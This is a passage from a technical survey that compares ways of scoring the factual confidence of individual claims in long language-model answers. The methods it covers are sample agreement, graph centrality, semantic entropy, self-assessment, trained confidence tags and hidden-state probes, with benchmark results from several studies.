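4. A formula scores each claim by how central it is in the resulting network.

The simplest such formula counts the lines that meet at a claim. This is the same as checking the claim against whole answers with yes-or-no verdicts. Closeness centrality, the formula that worked best for Jiang and colleagues, uses distances instead. The distance $d$ between two points is the number of lines on the shortest route between them. In a connected network with $m$ answers and $n$ claims, Bouchard and colleagues compute closeness as

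$$\text{closeness}(s) = \frac{m + 2(n-1)}{\sum_{v \neq s} d(s, v)}.$$

The sum runs over all other claims and answers. The numerator is the smallest value the sum can take, since a claim is at least one step from each answer and at least two steps from every other claim. A claim that appears in every answer therefore scores 1.

A small network with three answers about the painter shows what closeness adds.

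| Claim | Found in answers | Share of answers | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Bergen | 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| She studied painting | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| She moved to Oslo in 1921 | 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| She won a prize in Paris | 1 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| She married a sailor | 3 | 0.33 | 0.52 |

The prize and the marriage each appear in one answer, so a simple count scores them equally. Closeness ranks the prize higher because it appears in answer 1, whose other claims mostly recur elsewhere. The marriage is more doubtful because it appears in answer 3, which shares only the birthplace with the others. In the networks that Jiang and colleagues built for GPT-3.5, false claims were, on average, further from other claims than true ones were.

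Jiang and colleagues tested the method on 100 of the FActScore names with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. GPT-4-Turbo labelled the claims using the relevant Wikipedia articles. With five answers in the network, closeness had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89, which was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than simple agreement. With ten answers, its AUROC was 0.86 to 0.90, which was 0.02 to 0.05 higher. Closeness also scored higher than simple agreement in every test on a second set of subjects, adapted from PopQA questions.

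Bouchard and colleagues found a much smaller advantage for graph signals. In their tests on biographies, the best graph signal beat plain entailment by less than 0.01 with every model, but plain entailment had the higher AUPRC.

Ties probably explain part of the difference. When each verdict is yes or no, agreement among five answers can take only a handful of values, so many true and false claims get the same score. Closeness breaks many of these ties. Bouchard and colleagues' plain entailment score averages probabilities, which rarely tie, so the graph has fewer ties to break. Jiang and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the advantage of closeness shrank with all three models when they doubled the number of answers. Adding the model's stated confidence, which also breaks ties, improved simple agreement in most of their tests.

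The two studies also scored different claims. Jiang and colleagues included claims from all five answers, whereas Bouchard and colleagues scored only those in the original answer. A claim that appears in only one sampled answer is more likely to be false and gets a low agreement score, so including many such claims makes true and false claims easier to separate. This may be one reason Jiang and colleagues report higher AUROCs for simple agreement as well.

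Pooling the claims is still useful for writing a new answer. Jiang and colleagues discarded the claims with low closeness and had GPT-3.5 write an answer from the rest. With the threshold set so that 95% of the claims were correct, this answer contained 70% more true claims than the one from the best competing method.

### Turning the claim into a question

One could also take a single sentence and have the model write it again several times. Farquhar and colleagues found that this fails because the new sentences often cover a different subject, such as the person's family instead of their profession. The sentences then disagree even if the model knows all the facts. To keep the subject fixed, Farquhar and colleagues turn each claim into questions:

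1. A language model splits the text into claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions to which the claim might be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible. The prompt includes the text that came before the claim.
4. An NLI model sorts the three answers and the original claim into groups with the same meaning.
5. The semantic entropy of these groups measures the uncertainty for that question, and the average over the six questions is the uncertainty for the claim.

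If $p(g)$ is the share of the four statements that falls into group $g$, semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{g} p(g) \log p(g).$$

The entropy is 0 if all four statements mean the same thing, 0.56 if three match and one differs, and 1.39 if all four differ. Farquhar and colleagues set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", so a refusal counts as doubt, much as an omission does in plain entailment.

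The formula ignores which group contains the original claim. If all three new answers agree with one another and contradict the claim, the entropy is 0.56. It is also 0.56 if two answers support the claim and one does not, although the first case is much stronger evidence of an error.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They labelled all 150 claims by hand and found 45 false. Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than two forms of self-assessment. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and the other was a version of P(True) that also showed GPT-4 the new answers. With only 45 false claims, each AUROC has a sampling error of roughly 0.05. The test also didn't compare the method with checking claims against whole new answers, so it is evidence only that re-asking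 works better than self-assessment.

### How the designs compare on the same biographies

Bouchard and colleagues provide the missing comparison. The table gives the AUROC of the best signal from each family on their biographies, with verbalized confidence as a baseline. Matching is not in the table because they ran it only on sentences.

| Model | Whole answers | Graph | Re-asking | Verbalized confidence |
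|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Whole-answer checking and graph-based signals score almost the same, and both score well above re-asking. The order was the same on the study's science and geography questions, though scores were lower. Bouchard and colleagues place verbalized confidence between the two leading families and re-asking. On biographies, however, it clearly beat the best re-asking signal only with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4. The two signals were level when the model was Gemini-2.5-Flash, and re-asking was ahead with the other two models. But verbalized confidence needs only one short query per claim, so re-asking offers little in return for its additional work.

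Picking each family's best signal after seeing the results slightly favours families with many versions. This has little effect on whole-answer checking, because plain entailment was the best version throughout.

Bouchard and colleagues attribute the poor results of re-asking to the small size of the claims. For the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor," the obvious question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer. A model may give a different correct answer each time, and the variety will look like doubt. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives the answer away. The full sentence in the biography listed all five professions, so the natural question is which professions she held, and only the complete list is correct.

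The sentence results support this explanation. Re-asking had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.69 on whole sentences, higher than on claims with every model, even though the other designs did worse on sentences. Small claims can also lose their context, which makes it hard to write a suitable question. Bouchard and colleagues manually checked 410 claims and found 13 that a reader could not interpret without the surrounding text.

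Farquhar and colleagues used larger units. They extracted about seven claims from an average biography of 442 characters, or roughly 70 words. Bouchard and colleagues, who extracted 22 to 24 claims from only slightly longer biographies, suggest that the larger units are why re-asking worked better in the earlier study.

Other differences between the two studies could matter just as much. Farquhar and colleagues asked six questions per claim, while Bouchard and colleagues asked only one. Farquhar and colleagues also included the original claim when they grouped the answers, whereas Bouchard and colleagues' formula compares the new answers only with one another. If the biography gives the wrong university and the model then names the right one six times, this formula rates the false claim as certain. No study has yet varied only the size of the claims, so the formula may partly explain why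 re-asking failed on small claims.

Whole-answer checking worked less well on sentences than on claims, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72 compared with 0.72 to 0.79. A sentence contained nearly five claims on average, and a new answer has to repeat all of them to entail the sentence, so many true sentences receive low scores. A single unsupported claim also makes a sentence count as false, so only 35% to 53% of sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of claims. The sentence and claim scores are not strictly comparable, because Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims but kept subjective sentences.

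The newer *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different ranking. It uses the same kind of graph as Jiang and colleagues but sorts the claims and answers into nested clusters. A claim's uncertainty is the sum of the entropy along the path from the largest cluster down to the claim. Claims in densely connected parts of the graph have low uncertainty. The table gives the AUROC on FActScore names with ten sampled answers.

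| Model | SeSE | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Simple agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.62 |

These models are newer than those in the other studies, but the comparison is hard to trust. Simple agreement scored far below the 0.80 to 0.85 that Jiang and colleagues measured, while semantic entropy scored far above the 0.59 to 0.63 that Bouchard and colleagues found on claims. The newer models alone are unlikely to explain both differences, so the implementations probably differ in important ways. Zhao, Peng and colleagues also left out closeness, the most obvious competitor on the same graph, so we can't tell from their results whether SeSE improves on closeness or plain entailment.

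### Number of samples and cost

For whole-answer checking, Bouchard and colleagues found that using three new answers instead of one raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. More answers give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats a claim, but they don't help with errors the model repeats every time or true facts it rarely mentions.

Jiang and colleagues saw slightly larger gains from going from five answers to ten. On the biographies, simple agreement improved by 0.02 to 0.03, perhaps because more answers also mean fewer ties, while closeness improved by about 0.01. SeSE worked best with nine or ten answers. Bouchard and colleagues did not vary the number of samples for graphs or re-asking, so their advice that five are enough applies mainly to whole-answer checking.

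The designs differ much more in the work they require after sampling. With 25 claims per answer and ten new answers, whole-answer checking takes 10 × 25 = 250 comparisons. Matching each claim to its closest counterpart takes 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250, because it compares every original claim with every claim in each new answer. A graph needs about 750, since the merged list of claims is roughly three times as long as the original.

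Whole-answer checking took about 2.5 hours for a full set of prompts on one modest graphics card (an NVIDIA T4), and the graph signals took about 7.5 hours. Matching claims would have taken more than 60 hours at the same speed. These times exclude the time language models need to generate text. Whole-answer checking needs 11 generations per prompt, ten for the new answers and one to split the original into claims. The graph signals need about 31, because a model also has to split the new answers and merge their claims.

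Re-asking generates the most text, even though it does not require new versions of the whole answer. Bouchard and colleagues' version needs one question and six short answers for each claim, or 176 generations for 25 claims. Farquhar and colleagues' version needs 20 generations per claim, two to write the questions and 18 to answer them, which would come to about 500 for the same 25 claims.

Bouchard and colleagues recommend plain entailment against five whole answers as the default. For 25 claims, this takes 125 comparisons and six generations.

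## Signals from asking the model about its own claims

Agreement signals need several new answers to score a claim. Asking the model about the claim takes one short query, or none if the model states its confidence as it writes. This approach assumes a model can recognise some of the errors it has just made. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* supports this assumption by citing earlier findings that language models are better at judging statements than at generating text.

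### Ways of asking

Suppose the answer about the painter from Bergen contains the claim "She won a prize in Paris". A researcher can get the model's own judgement of it in four ways:

- P(True) on the isolated claim. The prompt contains only the claim and tells the model to judge it from internal knowledge, replying "True" or "False". The score is the probability of the token "True", so two claims that both get the reply "True" can still score 0.97 and 0.62.
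- P(True) with context. The prompt also includes the passage that contained the claim, or the request that produced the passage.
- A rating. The model writes a number from 0 (not confident at all) to 10 (absolutely confident).
- An inline tag. The model adds a confidence number to each sentence while it writes the answer.

If the prompt contains only the claim, no other claim can influence the verdict. But the claim must then make sense on its own, so one that refers to a painter as "she" has to be rewritten to include her name. Including the passage the claim came from also makes clear who "she" is, but it shows the model its own earlier assertion, which may sway the verdict. *Atomic Calibration* labels the context a "topic" in its prompt and instructs the model not to use it to evaluate the statement.

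Inline tags require the least computation because they need neither a second query nor a program to split the answer into claims. However, the model has to generate each tag before it has written the rest of the answer. Each tag also covers a whole sentence, so it doesn't identify which of several claims in that sentence is doubtful.

### Results on biographies

*Atomic Calibration* compares P(True) and ratings with resampling agreement on the same claims. Each model wrote biographies for the 500 FActScore names. To measure agreement, each model also wrote 20 new answers per prompt, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct checked whether each new answer supported the claim. The table gives AUROC for the three smallest models. The study also covers four larger models and two other test sets.

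| Model | Agreement | P(True), isolated claim | P(True) with context | Rating from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.831 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.711 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.819 | 0.752 | 0.775 | 0.650 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 0.838 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.642 |

Agreement scores 0.04 to 0.09 higher than the better version of P(True), and ratings score lowest with every model. Agreement's lead depends on treating a new answer that omits the claim as evidence against it, since its score dropped to about 0.65 when such answers were ignored.

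On biographies, adding context improved P(True) only for Mistral. Claims in a biography usually name their subject, so there is little for the context to clarify. Context helped more on the other two test sets. The rating prompt also includes the context, so missing context can't explain why ratings did worse than P(True).

Self-assessment was also badly calibrated. Only 40% to 50% of each model's claims were correct, and the models rated most of them too highly. P(True) had an ECE of 0.25 to 0.36 and ratings had an ECE of 0.27 to 0.45, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for agreement. In Mistral's biographies, 40% of the claims were correct and its ratings had an ECE of 0.445, which an average rating of about 8.5 out of 10 would produce.

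Self-assessment took 30 minutes for 500 prompts, while agreement took 1.3 hours with 20 new answers. Agreement might be as fast as P(True) with five new answers, which Bouchard and colleagues found nearly as good as ten.

P(True) did much better here than in the tests of token likelihood, where its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.64 on automatically labelled biographies. The studies used different models, prompts and labels, so the cause is uncertain, but the choice of names is a likely factor. Fadeeva and colleagues used well-known people, while the 500 names in *Atomic Calibration* vary widely in popularity, which can raise pooled AUROC.

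*Atomic Calibration* also divided each answer into five parts and averaged the confidence scores in each. P(True) and ratings fell from the first part to the last, which fits Fadeeva and colleagues' suggestion that models state the easy facts first. Agreement with the new answers was lowest in the middle, probably because biographies tend to open and close with general statements, such as that a person is famous, which the new answers repeat. The two kinds of signal therefore respond to different properties of a claim.

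### Why written numbers separate poorly

When a model states its confidence as a number, it uses very few different values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, to classify 872 film reviews as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. It gave 95 for more than half of the reviews.

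Tied scores limit AUROC. Suppose a model scores 60% of the true claims and 50% of the false claims at 95. Then 30% of the pairs of one true and one false claim are tied, and each tie counts as half, so AUROC could not exceed 0.85 even if every other pair were in the right order.

Ties also leave a user with few thresholds to choose from. In the test on film reviews, discarding the least confident 23.6% of classifications gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. Getting above 98% required the next available threshold, which discarded 39.7%.

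This clustering occurs in more than one model and on more than one scale. Across four classification tasks, the five most common values covered 92% of Qwen3-32B's answers and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Letting the models reason first reduced these shares only to 89% and 90%. The clustering was worse on a scale from 0 to 9, where the top five values covered 99% of the answers from both models.

Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a remedy that uses the probabilities behind the digits. If the model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. With $x_1$ for the tens digit and $x_2$ for the units digit, the new score is

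$$\text{conf} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \cdot P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \cdot P(x_2 = d).$$

Suppose the model writes "95" for two claims. For both, the units digit is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which contributes 4 points. The tens digits differ:

| Claim | Probabilities of the tens digit | Tens | Units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9: 0.95, 8: 0.05 | 89.5 | 4 | 93.5 |
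| B | 9: 0.70, 8: 0.20, 6: 0.10 | 85 | 4 | 89 |

The claims tie on the plain numbers, but claim A ranks first on the weighted scores. The formula is approximate because it treats the two digits as independent. The units digit depends on the tens digit, and the units digit's probabilities are available only for the tens digit the model wrote.

On the film reviews, weighting increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630. A user could then exceed 98% accuracy by discarding 28.1% of the classifications instead of 39.7%. The method needs no additional text from the model, but it needs token probabilities, so Merdjanovska and colleagues could not apply it to Claude.

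The ranking improved much less, with average AUROC over the four tasks rising only from 0.661 to 0.670. Breaking the ties therefore solved the threshold problem but did little to help the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. At least on these tasks, the larger weakness is that the model is often just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

These were classification tasks, so the gain could differ for claims in long answers. In *Atomic Calibration*, P(True) beat the ratings by 0.03 to 0.13. Ties may matter more there, but we can't tell how much of the gap comes from them, because P(True) also uses a different question and the study did not test weighted ratings.

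Coarse scores can also distort comparisons between signals. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured how accuracy rises as a user discards more of the least confident answers. Many researchers draw straight lines between the available thresholds, which makes a signal look as if it offers intermediate thresholds that no user could choose. When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced these lines with steps, agreement among four samples fell from first to last in a ranking of five methods.

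### Training a model to tag its sentences

Training may help if models are overconfident by default. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It, two open models from 2024, to end each sentence with a confidence tag from 0 to 10. GPT-4o rated the accuracy of each sentence in a set of answers after checking it against web pages, and the models first learned, through supervised training, to imitate answers tagged with those ratings.

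A second stage used one of two methods. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes several tagged answers to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs, making the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Both outputs in a pair had the same sentences, but the better one had the checker's ratings as tags and the worse one had random wrong ratings.

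The GRPO reward compares each tag with the checker's rating. With both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and with $c_i$ for the tag and $f_i$ for the rating of sentence $i$, its main part is

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( 1 + \frac{f_i \log c_i + (1 - f_i) \log (1 - c_i)}{R_{\max}} \right).$$

The constants $\lambda$ and $R_{\max}$ only set the scale. For a completely false sentence, $f_i$ is 0 and the fraction's numerator is $\log(1 - c_i)$. The penalty is then 0.11 for a tag of 1, 0.69 for a tag of 5 and 2.30 for a tag of 9, so the penalty for a false sentence tagged 9 is about twenty times the penalty for one tagged 1.

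With the logarithmic reward, the model also does best by reporting its actual confidence. If a sentence has a 70% chance of being true, the expected reward is highest at a confidence of 0.7. A simpler reward based on the distance between $c_i$ and $f_i$ would be highest at a confidence of 1, which encourages overconfidence. On WildHallucinations, the logarithmic reward gave a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.108 for the distance and 0.087 for the squared distance.

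Zhang and colleagues trained on WildHallucinations and also tested on biographies of the 183 people in FActScore. To compare signals fairly, they computed every signal on the same fixed text. Their checker gives graded ratings instead of yes-or-no labels, so they report Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings match. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. An AUROC of 0.75 corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.43 when labels are yes-or-no and half the claims are true. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on biographies, using a version of ECE for graded labels.

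| Signal | Spearman correlation | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Inline tags, untrained model | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Rating asked for afterwards | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| P(True) with context | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| P(True) after fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Resampling agreement (LUQ) | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Inline tags, supervised training only | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Inline tags, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Inline tags, DPO | 0.66 | 0.07 |

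Without training, ratings requested after the model had written the paragraph had a higher correlation than inline tags, by 0.04 to 0.13, for both models on all three test sets. The model sees the full paragraph when asked afterwards, which may help. With training, inline tags did better on biographies.

Most of the gain in discrimination came from supervised training, in which the model imitated checked labels, while GRPO and DPO mainly improved calibration. Supervised training raised the correlation of the tags from 0.01 to 0.56 but left the calibration error about the same. GRPO and DPO then cut the error by more than two thirds and raised the correlation by about 0.1. On WildHallucinations, GRPO reduced the error from 0.152 to 0.025, while the correlation rose only from 0.51 to 0.57.

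The second stage mattered more for ranking on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions and the only test for which Zhang and colleagues report AUROC. Supervised training alone gave an AUROC of 0.56, adding GRPO gave 0.69, and adding DPO gave 0.71. Agreement still scored slightly higher, at 0.73.

The comparison with the untrained signals may overstate the benefit of training. P(True) had a correlation of only 0.17 on these biographies, although it reached an AUROC of 0.745 with the same model in *Atomic Calibration*. Scoring sentences instead of claims and using a different prompt may explain some of the difference.

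Trained tags are much better calibrated than agreement scores but rank sentences only slightly better. Their ranking lead over LUQ, an agreement method, was 0.01 to 0.02 on Llama's biographies and 0.03 to 0.06 on Gemma's. LUQ is also not the strongest agreement method to compare against, since its contrasted entailment score never beat plain entailment in tests by Bouchard and colleagues. The clearest advantage of tags is speed. A trained Gemma model wrote and tagged answers to 792 prompts about 20 times as fast as LUQ scored them.

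Each tag depends partly on the ones before it. When Zhang and colleagues hid the earlier tags, the correlation on WildHallucinations fell from 0.57 to 0.43 for GRPO and from 0.60 to 0.52 for DPO. They suggest that an earlier tag gives the model a reference point for the next. But the models had always seen earlier tags during training, so the unfamiliar format could also have caused the drop.

In two sample answers, the DPO model gave low tags to two false statements but a high tag to another. In an answer about stiff person syndrome, an autoimmune disease, it gave a 2 to the false statement that doctors treat the disease with antibiotics and a 4 to a false statement about its cause. The correct sentences got 7 to 9. In an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case on expert testimony, the model gave an 8 to the false statement that the task of evaluating such evidence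 passed to a panel of scientific advisers. The ruling gave that task to the trial judge, as the model itself wrote three sentences later.

Digit weighting assumes that when a model puts less than full probability on 10, most of the rest goes to 9 and 8. Whether this holds also depends on training. For one correct sentence, the GRPO model ranked the candidates 10, 9, 8 and so on. After supervised training alone, the second most likely candidate was 0, which would lower the sentence's weighted score. Zhang and colleagues show this for only a few sentences.

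### Training a model to rate claims before it answers

*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) presents CURE, a method in which the model reasons about the question, lists the claims it could make, and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1. The model then writes its final answer from the claims rated 0.8 or higher. CURE scores claims instead of sentences, and it doesn't need a separate tool to split the text into claims.

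Training has four steps:

1. Supervised training teaches the format. A larger model first corrects the confidence scores in the examples, setting them above 0.8 for supported claims, around 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones.
2. GRPO rewards claims that are relevant, can be checked and match the reasoning.
3. DPO teaches confidence. Each pair contains the same claims, but one version has corrected scores.
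4. GRPO rewards accurate claims. With $z_k$ equal to 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a false one, the reward is $\sum_k (z_k - 0.6)$. A correct claim therefore earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being right. The update skips the tokens that express confidence, to protect what the model learned in step 3.

Liu and Wang tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on biographies and on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. Their baselines were the untrained model's token probabilities and LitCab, which learns a small adjustment to those probabilities.

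| Signal | FactBench AUROC | FactBench ECE | Biographies AUROC | Biographies ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.541 | 0.162 | 0.691 | 0.124 |
| LitCab | 0.575 | 0.212 | 0.693 | 0.125 |
| CURE after step 1 | 0.563 | 0.137 | 0.620 | 0.361 |
| CURE after step 2 | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.618 | 0.438 |
| CURE after step 3 | 0.648 | 0.159 | 0.688 | 0.195 |
| CURE after step 4 | 0.667 | 0.136 | 0.676 | 0.189 |

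On FactBench, the complete method beat both baselines, and discrimination improved with every step. Step 3 raised AUROC by 0.04 but did not improve ECE, even though Liu and Wang call it calibration optimization. On biographies, the same step raised AUROC by 0.07 and more than halved ECE. Training can therefore improve the ranking of claims, although the final AUROC on biographies was below that of the untrained model's token probabilities.

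The table compares signals on different claims, because training also changed what the model wrote. The share of correct claims in its biographies rose from 46% to 66%. If training removed the most obvious errors, the remaining ones may be harder to detect, which would lower AUROC without making the confidence scores worse. With Qwen3-4B, a smaller reasoning model, CURE beat token probabilities on both test sets, 0.661 to 0.512 on FactBench and 0.672 to 0.513 on biographies.

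Liu and Wang also tried rewarding accuracy and calibration together with GRPO. As the model learned to make more correct claims, high confidence was increasingly justified, and about 95% of its confidence scores ended up above 0.9. AUROC did not exceed 0.621 on FactBench. Rewarding calibration alone with GRPO lowered ECE from 0.157 to 0.136 but left AUROC at about 0.60.

They attribute this to GRPO giving a single reward to a whole output. Outputs differ mainly in how many of their claims are correct, which masks differences in how well the confidence scores fit. A DPO pair avoids this because both versions contain the same claims. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GRPO also improved calibration more than ranking, although the ranking did change.

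Having a model explain its confidence does not make the number reliable. In one example, a CURE model after step 1 was asked to continue the series hydrogen, lithium, boron. It claimed that these were the first three elements of the periodic table, explained that it had seen this in many sources, and gave the claim a confidence of 0.99. They are elements 1, 3 and 5.

Liu and Wang did not test resampling agreement, P(True) or ratings from an untrained model, so how CURE compares with the other signals is unknown. Like probes, CURE and LoVeC need sentences or claims with truth labels for training.

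## Signals from probes on internal activations

LoVeC and CURE change what a model writes. A probe needs similar truth labels but, as a separate classifier, can leave the model unchanged.

### How a linear probe works

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer updates the list using the tokens that came before. The list after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers. To build a probe, a researcher chooses which token's hidden state to read and at which layer.

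A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state $\mathbf{h}$ by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

Suppose a hidden state had only three numbers, 0.5, −1.0 and 2.0, and the probe had weights of 1.0, 0.4 and 0.6 and a constant of −0.5. The sum is 0.5 − 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.8, which the logistic function converts to a 0.69 probability that the claim is true. Training is ordinary logistic regression, which adjusts the weights so that true claims in the training data get high probabilities and false ones get low ones. Some probes predict the probability that a claim is false instead, so a higher score means the claim is more likely to be false.

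The truth labels usually come from an automatic checker. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band and colleagues, 2025) used the FActScore and LongFact checkers. The LongFact checker cost about $6.60 per 1,000 claims. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues) had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each entity.

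Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024. These probes are trained without truth labels to predict, from hidden states alone, how high the semantic entropy would be across several sampled answers. Obeso and colleagues report that the probes are less accurate than sampled semantic entropy but competitive with it. Like sampled semantic entropy, they miss errors that the model repeats in every answer.

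### Early tests on short facts

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) compared probes with other confidence signals on single facts in *Factual Confidence of LLMs*, before anyone had compared them on long answers. They took true statements from Wikipedia data, such as "Victor Hugo was born in France", and made false ones by replacing the answer with another of the same type, such as "China". They trained their probe, a small three-layer network, on about 54,000 of these statements and tested it on 13,600 others, with eight open models from the Falcon and Mistral families.

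For the seven models with published figures, the probe's AUPRC was between 0.87 and 0.96, where guessing gives 0.5. This was on average 0.3 higher than the AUPRC for the mean log-probability of the statement's tokens. Stated confidence came close to the probe only for Mistral 7B Instruct. Mahaut and colleagues could not test resampling agreement on these statements because the method needs a question that the model can answer repeatedly. They did test it on questions, where a probe that predicted from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly also did better than agreement.

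Mahaut and colleagues point out that training on labelled examples gives the probe an advantage over signals that use none. When they tested the same probes on statements built from another dataset, PopQA, AUPRC fell by 0.15 to 0.31. The false statements were also artificial. Few models would write that Victor Hugo was born in China, and the errors models do make may be harder to detect.

### Probing extracted claims

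Han and colleagues applied probes to claims from long answers. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes one long answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims, rewrites them so that each makes sense alone, and records which words of the answer each claim came from.
3. A model reads the claim by itself, without the prompt or the rest of the answer. This can be the model that wrote the answer or a smaller one.
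4. The probe takes the hidden state of the claim's last token and predicts whether the claim is true.

For example, an answer about the linguist Alexander Vovin contained the false claim that he was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The probe gave this claim a probability of 0.48.

The choice of token matters because a language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state of the first token contains nothing about the rest of the claim. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on held-out LongFact claims was 0.55 for the first token, 0.77 for the second-to-last and 0.80 for the last. The last token is normally a punctuation mark, and Han and colleagues suggest that this uniform ending helps because the probe doesn't have to handle differences in format.

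The best layers for this model were near the middle, around layer 14 of 32. Using a more flexible classifier (XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees) or reading five layers at once made little difference, and the best score for every combination was between 0.79 and 0.80.

For the main comparison, Han and colleagues trained a probe for each model on 1,500 to 4,500 claims from LongFact answers. They tested each probe on biographies of 30 people, which contained roughly 1,600 to 2,100 claims per model. The probes' AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.76 for Llama models with 3 billion to 405 billion parameters.

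The probes beat Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy, a version of P(True), and a prompt that asked the model to check each claim in the context of its answer. They scored about the same as two stronger agreement signals, closeness centrality (Jiang and colleagues' graph method) and a combination of simple agreement and the model's stated confidence. Han and colleagues show the other signals' scores only in a chart, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

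If closeness matched a probe that scored about 0.75, it must have scored well below the 0.84 to 0.90 that Jiang and colleagues measured, but within the 0.73 to 0.80 that Bouchard and colleagues found for graph signals. It therefore seems plausible that closeness and the probe performed equally well, but the sample is small. All the claims come from 30 biographies, and claims about one person tend to be right or wrong together, so the true margin of error is probably larger than the reported 0.01. Han and colleagues also ran semantic entropy on only a fifth of the claims because it takes so much computation.

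The probe's clearest advantage is speed. It needs one pass through the model for each short claim and used up to 100 times less computation than the graph method with ten new answers. The saving would be smaller compared with plain entailment with five whole answers, the method Bouchard and colleagues recommend. Labels for the largest training set would cost about $30 at the price above.

Han and colleagues also describe their probes as well calibrated, but their evidence is a chart of how accuracy rises as the lowest-scoring claims are removed, which measures ranking instead of calibration. Even the ranking was poor with the 3-billion-parameter model. Removing claims by score worked better than removing them at random only after more than 70% had been removed.

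### Probing the answer as the model writes it

Obeso and colleagues run the probe while the model writes, so they don't need to extract claims. The probe reads the hidden state of every token at a layer 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. An entity's score is the highest hallucination probability among its tokens, so "in 1921" scores 0.8 if its tokens get 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. A program could flag the date as soon as the model writes it.

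Each label covers a whole entity, although the error may lie in a single token. In "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong. Training a probe to give every token in the phrase a high score would teach it to distrust "born" and "in". The training loss therefore has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega) \sum_{i} w_i \, \text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s} \text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big).$$

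BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss in logistic regression. It equals $-\log p$ for a hallucinated item and $-\log(1-p)$ for any other. The first sum runs over all tokens $i$, with a weight $w_i$ of 10 for tokens in entities and 1 for the rest. The second runs over entities $s$ and counts only the highest-scoring token in each. For a hallucinated entity whose two tokens score 0.1 and 0.9, the losses in the first sum are 2.30 and 0.11 before weighting, while the second sum adds 0.11. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns from every token at first and increasingly from the highest-scoring token in each entity.

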